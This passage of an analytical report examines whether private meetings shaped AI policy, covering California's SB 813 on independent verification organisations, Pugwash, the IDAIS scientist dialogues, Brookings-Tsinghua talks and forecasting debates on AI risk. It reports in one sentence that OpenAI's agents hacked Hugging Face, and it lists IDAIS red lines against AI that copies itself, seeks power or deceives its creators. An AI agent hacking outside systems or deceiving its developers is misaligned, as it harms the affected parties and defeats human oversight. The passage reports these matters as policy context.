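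Other people were working on the same idea. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* describes a separate workshop on putting regulatory markets into practice, which also produced a report. The simpler idea of having outsiders test AI models was even more common. Anthropic publicly argued for it in March 2024, ten months before the Ashby Workshops.

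Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the IVO model, in which the government sets standards for outcomes, licensed expert organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and companies volunteer for the checks. A company that passes earns a sign of trustworthiness and "legal clarity".

If a state decides that chatbots for teenagers must not encourage self-harm, an IVO works out how to test for that, perhaps by running thousands of simulated conversations. A chatbot company pays for the test and can tell parents if it passes. When someone discovers a new way for chatbots to go wrong, the IVO can change its test the following week, while the legislature might need a year to change a law.

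The obvious weakness is that the company chooses the IVO that tests its chatbot. An IVO that fails too many chatbots will lose customers to a more lenient one unless the state supervises IVOs closely. The legal benefit makes this worse, because a certificate that protects a company in court is worth having even if nobody trusts it. But without the legal benefit, companies have less reason to pay for a test they might fail.

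### A bill about occupational therapists

Jerry McNerney, a state senator and former congressman, introduced SB 813 on 21 February 2025 as a bill to make occupational therapists keep clients' records for ten years instead of seven. On 26 March he replaced the whole text with Fathom's model. At the time, Fathom called the private bodies in its model multistakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs).

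People had 34 days to read the new text before its first hearing, but anyone who searched for AI bills in February would have missed the bill. Wiener had given the public much longer notice, though critics accused him of secrecy.

The date of the new text fits Freedman's story fairly well. If Fathom had finished its model before the January workshops, it might have had a text ready by February. But the date could also be explained by McNerney simply agreeing to carry the bill in March. He is not one of the eight guests Fathom names, and it is unclear how he and Fathom met. The documented link between the workshops and the bill is Fathom, which was the bill's sponsor, meaning the outside group that backed it and argued for it.

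Under the March text, the state's attorney general would have had to designate at least one MRO. If an AI product had an MRO's certificate when it injured someone or damaged property, anyone sued over it would have had a complete defence unless they had caused the harm intentionally.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the April hearing, harshly criticized the legal protection that certification would bring. It gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not win a lawsuit against the car company or the software developer, because neither had meant to kill anyone. The analysis argued that companies would have little reason to look for dangers after getting a certificate.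 A company using the software might even prefer not to look, in case the results made later harm seem intentional.

Consumer groups and trial lawyers opposed the bill for the same reason. Business groups also opposed it, partly because it kept industry out of the MROs. The bill's supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals, including academics who liked its flexibility. The analysis also cited, as background, ACR 215, the 2018 resolution that endorsed the Asilomar principles.

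McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A court would assume that the developer of a certified product had been careful, but the injured person could present evidence that the developer had not. This protected developers much less, since someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption also covered only developers, so the car company in the example would have lost its protection. The committee then approved the bill by 10 votes to 0, with Wiener voting in favour.

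### A sponsor that hoped to certify

The same staff analysis described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". Fathom had estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify. A coalition of consumer and children's groups doubted that anyone except perhaps Fathom could meet the requirements. Fathom was therefore asking the legislature to create a market in which Fathom might be one of very few sellers.

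Fathom says it is a nonprofit funded by philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including frontier labs. This reasonably answers the worry that AI companies are paying for its views, but it doesn't address the committee's point, because a nonprofit certifier can still earn fees from the companies it certifies. Freedman's history presents MROs as the solution that Fathom's research led to and does not mention that Fathom might become one.

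The Ashby guests were advising a convenor that might later earn money from their advice. A guest who knew that might have asked harder questions about who would supervise the certifiers. There is no public record of what Fathom told them, or of whether in January it had already thought of becoming an MRO. An organization that wants to be a certifier can still promote a good model. People who know how to test AI systems are likely to want to do it, and legislators would get worse advice if all of them had to stay out of the debate.

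The committee's staff put the conflict on the public record three months after the workshops. McNerney's amendments then required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules, under which an MRO would have had to report on its board, its donors and its income from certification.

### What was left by September 2026

The Senate Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills will cost, shelved SB 813 in May 2025. McNerney brought it back in January 2026. The new version removed the legal protection and added a new state commission to approve the certifiers, now called IVOs. The table lists the main versions.

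| Text | State body in charge | Effect in court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March 2025 | Attorney general | Certificate is a complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| 1 May 2025 | Attorney general | Court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care |
| 5 January 2026 | New AI commission | None |
| 2 July 2026 | New AI commission | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| 9 September 2026 (law) | Government Operations Agency | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |

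The Senate passed the January version by 31 votes to 7. In the Assembly, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough to judge AI in every industry. Fiscal analysts thought the commission and its work would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. In late August, McNerney dropped the commission and gave its remaining work to the state's existing Government Operations Agency. On 30 August the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate accepted the changes by 37 to 0. Newsom signed it on 9 September.

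The law gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Companies do not have to hire an IVO. An IVO can charge the companies it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Companies may have gained almost nothing from this provision, because courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California had pointed out in 2025. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, feared instead that it would lead courts to expect audits that were supposed to be voluntary.

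Fathom had wanted more legal protection for products that passed. In an account of its first year, it wrote that they would get "a rebuttable presumption of compliance or evidentiary support in litigation". California gave them only a weak form of evidentiary support.

The bill's supporters and opponents changed along with its text. A Senate analysis from January 2026 named Fathom as the bill's source and listed nine organisations against it. The 30 August analysis named McNerney as the source and listed only the Business Software Alliance as an opponent. By then Anthropic supported the bill, calling it a "simple but important step". The earlier opponents may not have written again about the final version, but most of what the consumer groups had objected to was gone.

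Fathom's model may eventually have more influence outside California. TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 813, complained that Ohio was considering its own IVO bill and that Connecticut was considering a pilot programme. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill that would require the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. The draft is closer to Hadfield and Clark's original plan than California's law is, because it would make hiring an IVO compulsory.

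The name "independent verification organisation" is unusual, so its appearance in a federal draft is decent evidence of Fathom's influence. It is weaker evidence that the workshops had influence, because Fathom was also lobbying in the usual ways. Fathom's *Media & Research* lists a letter to a House committee, a submission to the White House and a response to Newsom's working group.

### The evidence for each gathering

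Wiener's testimony is stronger than Fathom's because he wrote the bill and credited a meeting that other people had arranged, while Fathom credited its own event. But Freedman is more specific about which concerns the guests raised and how they affected the model. Wiener doesn't mention any proposal that he heard over dinner.

Neither set of documents goes back to the gatherings themselves. Wiener's begins with the outline of September 2023. A dated note from one of the dinners describing the same duties for developers would help a lot to show a link. Fathom could more easily settle its own case by publishing any draft it has of its model from late 2024 alongside the bill of March 2025. A draft that proposed private governance in general terms, without competing regulators, would support Freedman's account. The Chatham House Rule would not prevent this, since the draft need not identify any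 guest.

Comparison with other California bills gives slight evidence that the dinners influenced legislation, and some evidence that the workshops did not. Wiener's bill differed from those of his colleagues, whereas legislators repeatedly proposed independent audits of AI, as SB 813 did, without any help from Ashby. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted seven other bills from 2025 and 2026 that included an audit requirement at some stage, covering chatbots, health care and other uses. By July 2026 none had become law with the requirement intact. SB 813 differed mainly in its private certifiers and the legal protection they could give, and the legislature removed that protection. SB 813 may have passed where the others failed because it did not require anyone to do anything.

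### What public procedure changed

Originally, SB 1047 would have made AI developers easier to sue and SB 813 would have made them harder to sue, but neither change became law. California kept roughly its existing negligence law and added disclosure rules and a way to recognise qualified auditors.

Open-source developers narrowed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed what was left. Committee staff, trial lawyers and consumer groups dismantled the legal shield in SB 813, and cost probably contributed to the commission's removal. Of the people known to have reshaped the two bills, only Cuéllar is known to have attended the gathering behind either one. That should be fairly reassuring to critics who fear that a few guests can write a law over a weekend, at least in a state where a bill has to get through several committees and past a governor.

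The evidence is less reassuring about the gatherings' effect on the legislature's agenda. The legislature worked on Wiener's subject in 2024 and 2025 and on Fathom's in 2025 and 2026. People who thought either subject was a distraction could oppose the bills, but they could not get that time back. But the legislature also handled bills on chatbots, discrimination and health care in those years, so the two gatherings' subjects did not take up the whole agenda.

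Private influence can also come after both houses have passed a bill. Technology investors, including some longstanding allies of Newsom, reportedly lobbied him to veto SB 1047 at that stage. Such lobbying is harder to trace than a committee amendment because a conversation with a governor leaves no text to compare with the bill. The people who talked to Newsom in 2024 may have had more effect on whether the bill became law than the lab employees who talked to Wiener in 2023, even if those employees put the subject on the legislature's agenda.

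## Have unofficial meetings moved governments?

Governments that negotiate with a rival, unlike state legislatures, keep most of their papers secret for decades, so outsiders can't yet check how American and Chinese officials decided what to tell each other about AI. People who defend unofficial talks often point to the Cold War instead, because some of its archives have opened and many participants have written about what they did.

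### What the Pugwash conferences achieved

In July 1957, 22 scientists met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Seven came from the United States and three from the Soviet Union. They attended as individuals, but the conferences that followed drew many people who advised their governments. Jerome Wiesner went to one in Moscow in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

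Scholars give Pugwash the most credit for spreading an argument against missile defence. Some American strategists thought missile defence would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann made this case at the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, but the Soviet participants were mostly unconvinced. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who also rejected it. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

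The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in a 1992 article that a small group of American strategists and scientists had worked out the theory of arms control in the late 1950s, taken it into Kennedy's administration and passed it on to the Soviets, partly through Pugwash. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which drew on Soviet sources, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista similarly argued that contacts between scientists had helped to change Soviet policy on missile defence and nuclear testing. He added that such contacts could matter more in Moscow than in Washington. Few outsiders could reach a Soviet leader, but one who did could change policy quickly, whereas an American official who changed his mind still had to persuade Congress and the military.

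There are good reasons to doubt that Pugwash changed Soviet policy. The Soviet government decided which of its scientists could travel, so the scientists may have done more to carry its views abroad than to change them at home. By 1972 the United States was also building its own missile defences, and the Soviet defences around Moscow worked poorly, so the Soviets had reasons to want a limit whether or not anyone had explained the theory to them. Pugwash may have given them an argument that they took up only when it suited them.

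Another Pugwash idea reached the leaders of both governments but had little effect. At a 1962 conference, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic instruments to detect underground nuclear tests, so fewer foreign inspectors would have to enter either country. In a letter to Kennedy that December, Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept a few of the instruments. But the two sides could not agree on how many inspections they still needed, and the 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests.

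### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Some AI scientists consciously follow this model. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, written in Beijing in 2024, says that Cold War cooperation between scientists and governments "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe".

Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signatories of the first joint statement and 32 of the fourth, in 2025. Six people signed all four: Bengio, Russell, Yao, Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, and Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues. If familiarity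 matters as much as it seemed to on the American grant panels, that core group is an advantage.

Most signatories are academics. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed twice, and at least one person from each of the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun has signed, but none of the four lists identifies anyone as an employee of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A few signatories are close to government. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed three times, and a serving Singaporean official signed in Venice.

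Participants write the statement during the meeting. In Venice they spent the first day on subjects such as early warning signs and ways to verify a developer's claims, and turned the discussion into a text. They then presented it to policymakers who joined later, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The published accounts do not mention a vote, earlier drafts or anyone who refused to sign, so it is hard to tell how much the participants gave up to reach agreement.

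| Meeting | Subject | Main requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of advanced AI | Register and audit advanced models, and shut down unsafe ones |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | No AI that copies or improves itself on its own, seeks power, deceives its creators or helps build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Enforcing the red lines | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
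| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Compulsory safety tests, red lines that an international body can verify, designs that are safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Protect infrastructure, test models before release, screen orders for synthetic DNA |

The London statement is the most specific. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) prints it in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that criminals and terrorists with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on a level of hacking ability above which a company must test a model and perhaps delay its release. They wanted this agreement to be a "legal compact" instead of a set of promises. They thought the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

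### Looking for echoes in Chinese policy

Zhang, one of the founders, described the statements as a critical source for many governments' policies, "including China", in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice meeting. He did not name a policy. The organisers also report that participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic.

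Chinese policy did change in the direction the scientists wanted. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing dialogue, the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) described this as potentially important, although the leaders did not define the risks they meant. Xi Jinping had already called in October 2023 for AI to remain "always" under human control.

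But an expert committee of China's science ministry used that wording in September 2021, two years before the dialogues began at Ditchley. The committee's chair, Xue Lan, later signed three of the IDAIS statements, though he already had a direct way to influence Chinese policy.

Other ideas also reached the dialogues after appearing elsewhere. The Ditchley signatories asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Sheehan notes that Bengio, Yao and Xue had just made the same request in a paper. The Venice signatories, who included two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called AI safety a "global public good" two months after the laboratory and several Chinese policy advisers had published a report with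 nearly that title. This suggests that a Chinese idea passed into an international statement, which is also influence, but the opposite of the kind Zhang claimed.

The clearest change after a dialogue was at a company, Zhipu. Its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and in May it became the first Chinese firm to sign a set of international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. The meeting may have made him more comfortable making a public promise. Or he may have been willing to sign both from the start, which would explain why the organisers invited him.

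The effect of the 2025 meeting is hard to isolate because it overlapped with so much official activity. It took place alongside the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China released a global action plan on AI governance. The plan came out within days of the scientists' statement, so China had probably finished most of it beforehand. *Special Edition*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China, reports that Zheng Nanning warned at the conference about losing control of AI that improves itself. Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the party's top leadership, on AI that April, and he is not on any of the first four IDAIS lists.

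*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that Chinese standards-setters were paying more attention to loss of control by October 2025. A later collection of official remarks, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), includes a call to ensure humanity can "press the stop button at critical moments". The Ditchley signatories had asked for shutdown procedures in 2023, but a stop button is such a common image that the resemblance is weak evidence of their influence.

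Sheehan still gives a reason to take the scientists seriously. Professors sit on China's advisory bodies and have a stronger voice in AI policy than their American colleagues, who compete with company executives for attention. This resembles Evangelista's account of Moscow. If a dialogue changes the mind of someone like Xue, his new view could reach the leadership without any public record of where he got it. The dialogues' influence would be easier to show if a Chinese signatory described changing a position because of something a foreign scientist said at one.

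### The Brookings and Tsinghua talks

There is a stronger case that a less publicised series of meetings influenced a particular sentence. In July 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, approached Fu Ying, who chaired a security research centre at Tsinghua at the time, at a conference in Beijing about starting a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place that October, and the two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026. They met in third countries, or by video during the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue.

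In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), participants explained how they built some trust. They published nothing about the talks for the first few years, and left time for dinners and side conversations. Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought these were especially useful. If each country believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers, it may cut corners on safety too. The memos showed each team that the other did understand them.

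They also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident. She deliberately made it impossible to tell which country the weapon belonged to. When they met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. The Chinese team wrote some of the scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices revealed what it feared most.

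Their main joint publication was a glossary. For the first six terms, which included "autonomous weapons systems", the teams compared the definitions each government had already published rather than trying to write a shared one. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that arguing about phrases such as "meaningful human control" helped show where the two sides saw risk differently, even when other conversations had become difficult.

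### Did they prepare the Biden and Xi statement?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House said both had affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*).

People involved in the talks describe their part in this differently. Colin Kahl, the head of the American team and a former under-secretary of defence, said only that the two teams had found they agreed on the principle and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the talks, said the progress had come from the glossary. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes the strongest claim, crediting five years of discussions in the dialogue with laying the "groundwork" for the decision.

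In April 2024, seven months before Lima, Kahl and Ryan Hass wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that both teams agreed humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording is close to that used in Lima, which suggests the participants did not invent the connection afterwards.

However, the American government did not need the talks to reach this position. In 2022 it had publicly promised, with Britain and France, to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. In November 2023 the China specialist Bonnie Glaser told Breaking Defense (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023) that the White House wanted to talk with Beijing about limits on AI in nuclear command. An expert quoted in the same article thought "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

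The change in Lima was that China's leader said it jointly with an American president. The Tsinghua team may have helped by reporting to Beijing that the Americans meant what they said and weren't setting a trap. No serving official from either country is publicly known to have confirmed this. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the Tsinghua researcher Sun Chenghao describes the Lima consensus at length without crediting the talks. He calls unofficial dialogue a "supplementary channel". Xiao Qian, who attended the talks from the first round, has said that tension between the countries made progress difficult and somewhat limited.

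The talks probably contributed a little to a statement that required little of either side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that the statement was not a formal agreement. It gave neither country a way to check how the other uses AI in its nuclear forces.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen in 2026

Biden and Xi had also agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. Their governments met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Hass, who used to handle China policy at the White House, called that meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides arrived with different ideas of its purpose. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

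Trump and Xi met again in Washington in late September. A week earlier, NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) had described an informal network of think tanks and universities where American and Chinese experts were already discussing AI's dangers. Experts thought the presidents had little chance of reducing the mistrust. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the presidents nevertheless agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. The name reflects their decision to call AI "super intelligence". They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

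The idea for the incident channel may have come from the unofficial talks. In an article written before Trump's May visit, Xiao suggested that the two countries strengthen "communication channels regarding major AI incidents" and mentioned the Track II talks as an existing foundation for such cooperation. Her proposal came before the channel, and she knows people who advise the Chinese government. But the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, so officials could easily have thought of one for AI themselves. OpenAI's agents had also hacked Hugging Face that summer, which gave both governments a new reason to want a way to ask each other what was happening.

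The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said the countries should keep AI "always under human control", the same words the 2021 committee used. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said humans must also always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

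Bessent's version resembles what the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed by April 2024, that people should oversee or control AI-enabled weapons. Sun had also suggested extending the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons, and thought unofficial talks could start working out which ones. There is no written text to compare with either proposal. No participant or official is publicly known to have said that the September or November agreements came out of the unofficial talks.

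The official dialogue has simpler explanations. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say it would help Washington learn about China's advances and weaknesses. Both governments also worry about terrorists and criminals using AI, which is the subject of *AI risks from non-state actors*, written by members of both the Brookings and Tsinghua delegations. The delegates may have helped officials see this common interest, or they may have picked the subject because they knew officials would listen.

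### Bletchley, where governments sent the invitations

Unlike in these dialogues, the British government chose the guests for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It published the names of the governments and organisations that would attend, but the meetings were mostly closed. The guests included the leading American labs, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent, the chip designers Nvidia and Arm, research institutes and a few campaign groups. China sent a vice-minister of science. Unions and rights groups had criticised the summit in an open letter.

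The summit's first product was the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised the risks of the most capable AI and the need to cooperate on them. Sheehan thought China's signature was significant, but he pointed out that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories. China had another reason to attend, since its officials feared being shut out of international rules on AI.

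The day before the summit, the Chinese and Western scientists from Ditchley had published a statement calling for compulsory registration and outside audits. At the summit, China and Western governments could agree to sign only a text without obligations. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading labs that governments should help test new models before release. Britain set up an institute to do this, which later became the AI Security Institute.

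Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report. For *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts reviewed the evidence on what AI can do and how dangerous it is. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts kept full control of the content. Bengio, who chairs the report, had helped convene the Ditchley meeting only weeks before he got the job. The British government probably didn't need that meeting to find him, since he was already one of the most cited scientists in the world.

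### What each kind of meeting can deliver

Only governments could have produced most of this. A group of professors can review the evidence, but they cannot pay for a laboratory that tests models every month or make 29 countries nominate advisers. Officials who sign even a vague text also put their government's reputation behind it.

Participants in unofficial talks have more time than government officials do. David Edelman, a former White House official who has taken part in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, said in Geneva that people in government rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams spent years comparing definitions, while the officials who met in Geneva in 2024 had not agreed on what they were there to discuss. Edelman also valued the "total deniability" of unofficial talks, which lets a government take up an idea or ignore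 it. This deniability also makes the talks' influence hard to measure, because a government that adopts an idea need not say where it came from.

Unofficial meetings can also continue when official relations break down. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams began meeting late in the first Trump administration and carried on through the pandemic and Biden's restrictions on chip exports. In Xiao's experience, new sanctions made the conversations harder but didn't end them. The official dialogue on AI met once between the Biden-Xi agreement of November 2023 and the Beijing summit of May 2026.

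Neither channel between Washington and Beijing necessarily includes the companies that train the models. Edelman noted that "intergovernmental" usually means companies and civil society are not invited. This mattered less for nuclear weapons, because governments owned them. If the two presidents wanted to slow the development of superintelligence, they would need to know what the labs could stop doing and how an inspector could check that they had stopped. At Bletchley, lab executives and a Chinese minister were at least in the same building, although the agreement on testing models did not include China.

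## Does talk between camps reduce disagreement?

At The Curve in October 2025, Sayash Kapoor and Daniel Kokotajlo spent three hours comparing what they expected from AI. Each had co-written a widely read piece that April. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was a lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect gradual change because businesses adopt new tools slowly and AI systems need real-world experience to improve.

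Supporters of private gatherings would expect a session like this to improve both men's judgement, while critics suspect that guests mostly reinforce each other's existing beliefs.

Kapoor and Kokotajlo agreed about the near future. Pariser reported that both thought the size of the coding tasks AI can complete alone might quadruple within a year, and that AI revenue might reach $60 billion to $70 billion in 2026. Both also saw a big gap between progress in the lab and use outside it. They disagreed about recursive self-improvement, which Kapoor's side thinks is a long way off if it ever happens. Pariser came away thinking that people often misread the "normal technology" view as a forecast of slower progress than its authors expect. Hearing the two sides talk can correct that kind of misunderstanding for an audience, even if neither speaker changes his mind.

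The following month, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in Asterisk, listed eleven points on which the camps agreed. The table shows four of them, with the dispute that remained.

| Subject | Shared view | Remaining dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests of AI ability | AI may beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How well high scores predict useful work |
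| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | How long such flaws will last after that |
| Alignment | Unsolved, so developers need other safeguards as well | Whether those safeguards would hold a superhuman system |
| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether it would lead to superintelligence or run into real-world bottlenecks |

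They also agreed on several policies, including independent audits, stronger whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. A legislator could act on these without deciding who is right about superintelligence.

Other agreements required smaller concessions from the two sides. All the authors accepted that "strong AGI" would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade, but they defined it as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan could hardly have disagreed, given that definition. They still expect people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least 50 years.

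### Where the joint article came from

The article appeared soon after the session at The Curve, but according to its notes, the discussions behind it began earlier. In July 2025, CSET, the Georgetown research centre that Helen Toner runs, hosted a two-day workshop. Kapoor attended, along with Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini later brought the authors together and wrote a first draft based on conversations "at the Curve, CSET, and elsewhere".

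The Curve therefore contributed to the article but did not start it, and the article would probably have appeared without The Curve. The event did not introduce the two sides either, since they had already debated in public at least three times, according to AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The notes don't name Kokotajlo among those at the July workshop, so the session in Berkeley may have helped to bring him in. Most of the credit belongs to the July workshop, where the participants had a specific question to answer.

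One change of opinion brought the camps slightly closer. Between the publication of *AI 2027* and November, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Eli Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. The three attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, and did not mention anything Kapoor or Narayanan had said.

### Five months of argument in 2022

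The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether debate reduces disagreement in large groups. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, usually less than two years ahead.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then talked with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, before the organisers merged the groups and let everyone argue and revise their answers. The rules, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, rewarded explanations that made other participants' forecasts more accurate, so people had a reason to persuade others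 as well as to forecast accurately.

The AI experts and superforecasters persuaded each other very little. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the researchers, defines a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. These forecasts are now historical because they predate ChatGPT.

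The tournament's early results gave neither superforecasters nor experts a reason to defer to the other group on long-term risk. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI. Experts had given an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%, to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time one did in July 2025. But people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly.

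The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats five-sixths of the others. A convenor who wants better predictions could therefore collect guests' written forecasts and publish the median, which takes ten minutes and doesn't require anyone to agree. The median would not correct an error that most of the guests share, as happened with the tournament's forecasts of AI progress.

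### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

An obvious objection to the results was that the two sides might never have properly understood each other. Participants had faced dozens of questions about many different dangers, some had lost interest, and some of the experts knew little about AI risk.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and AI risk as the only subject. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 people who thought AI was very unlikely to wipe out humanity and 11 who were seriously worried. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Most of the worried participants were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well.

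Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for evidence that might change their minds. Moderators stepped in when the forum became combative.

| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
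| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth, but the debate may explain little of the change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited an argument of the kind the project was meant to encourage, about how often other species had died out after humans arrived. The institute had also chosen people for their extreme forecasts, and such people tend to give more moderate forecasts when asked again. A comparison group that followed the news without debating anyone would have shown how much of the change had these other causes.

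By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. They still disagreed about how to set up the problem. The sceptics thought that many separate things would have to go wrong before AI killed everyone, while the worried group thought that many separate things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

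### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also wanted to know which future events would bring the two sides together. They called questions about such events cruxes, and collected about 250 ideas for them. A good crux has to be important and reasonably likely to produce a surprise, because a discovery that would convert everybody is no help if it will almost certainly never happen.

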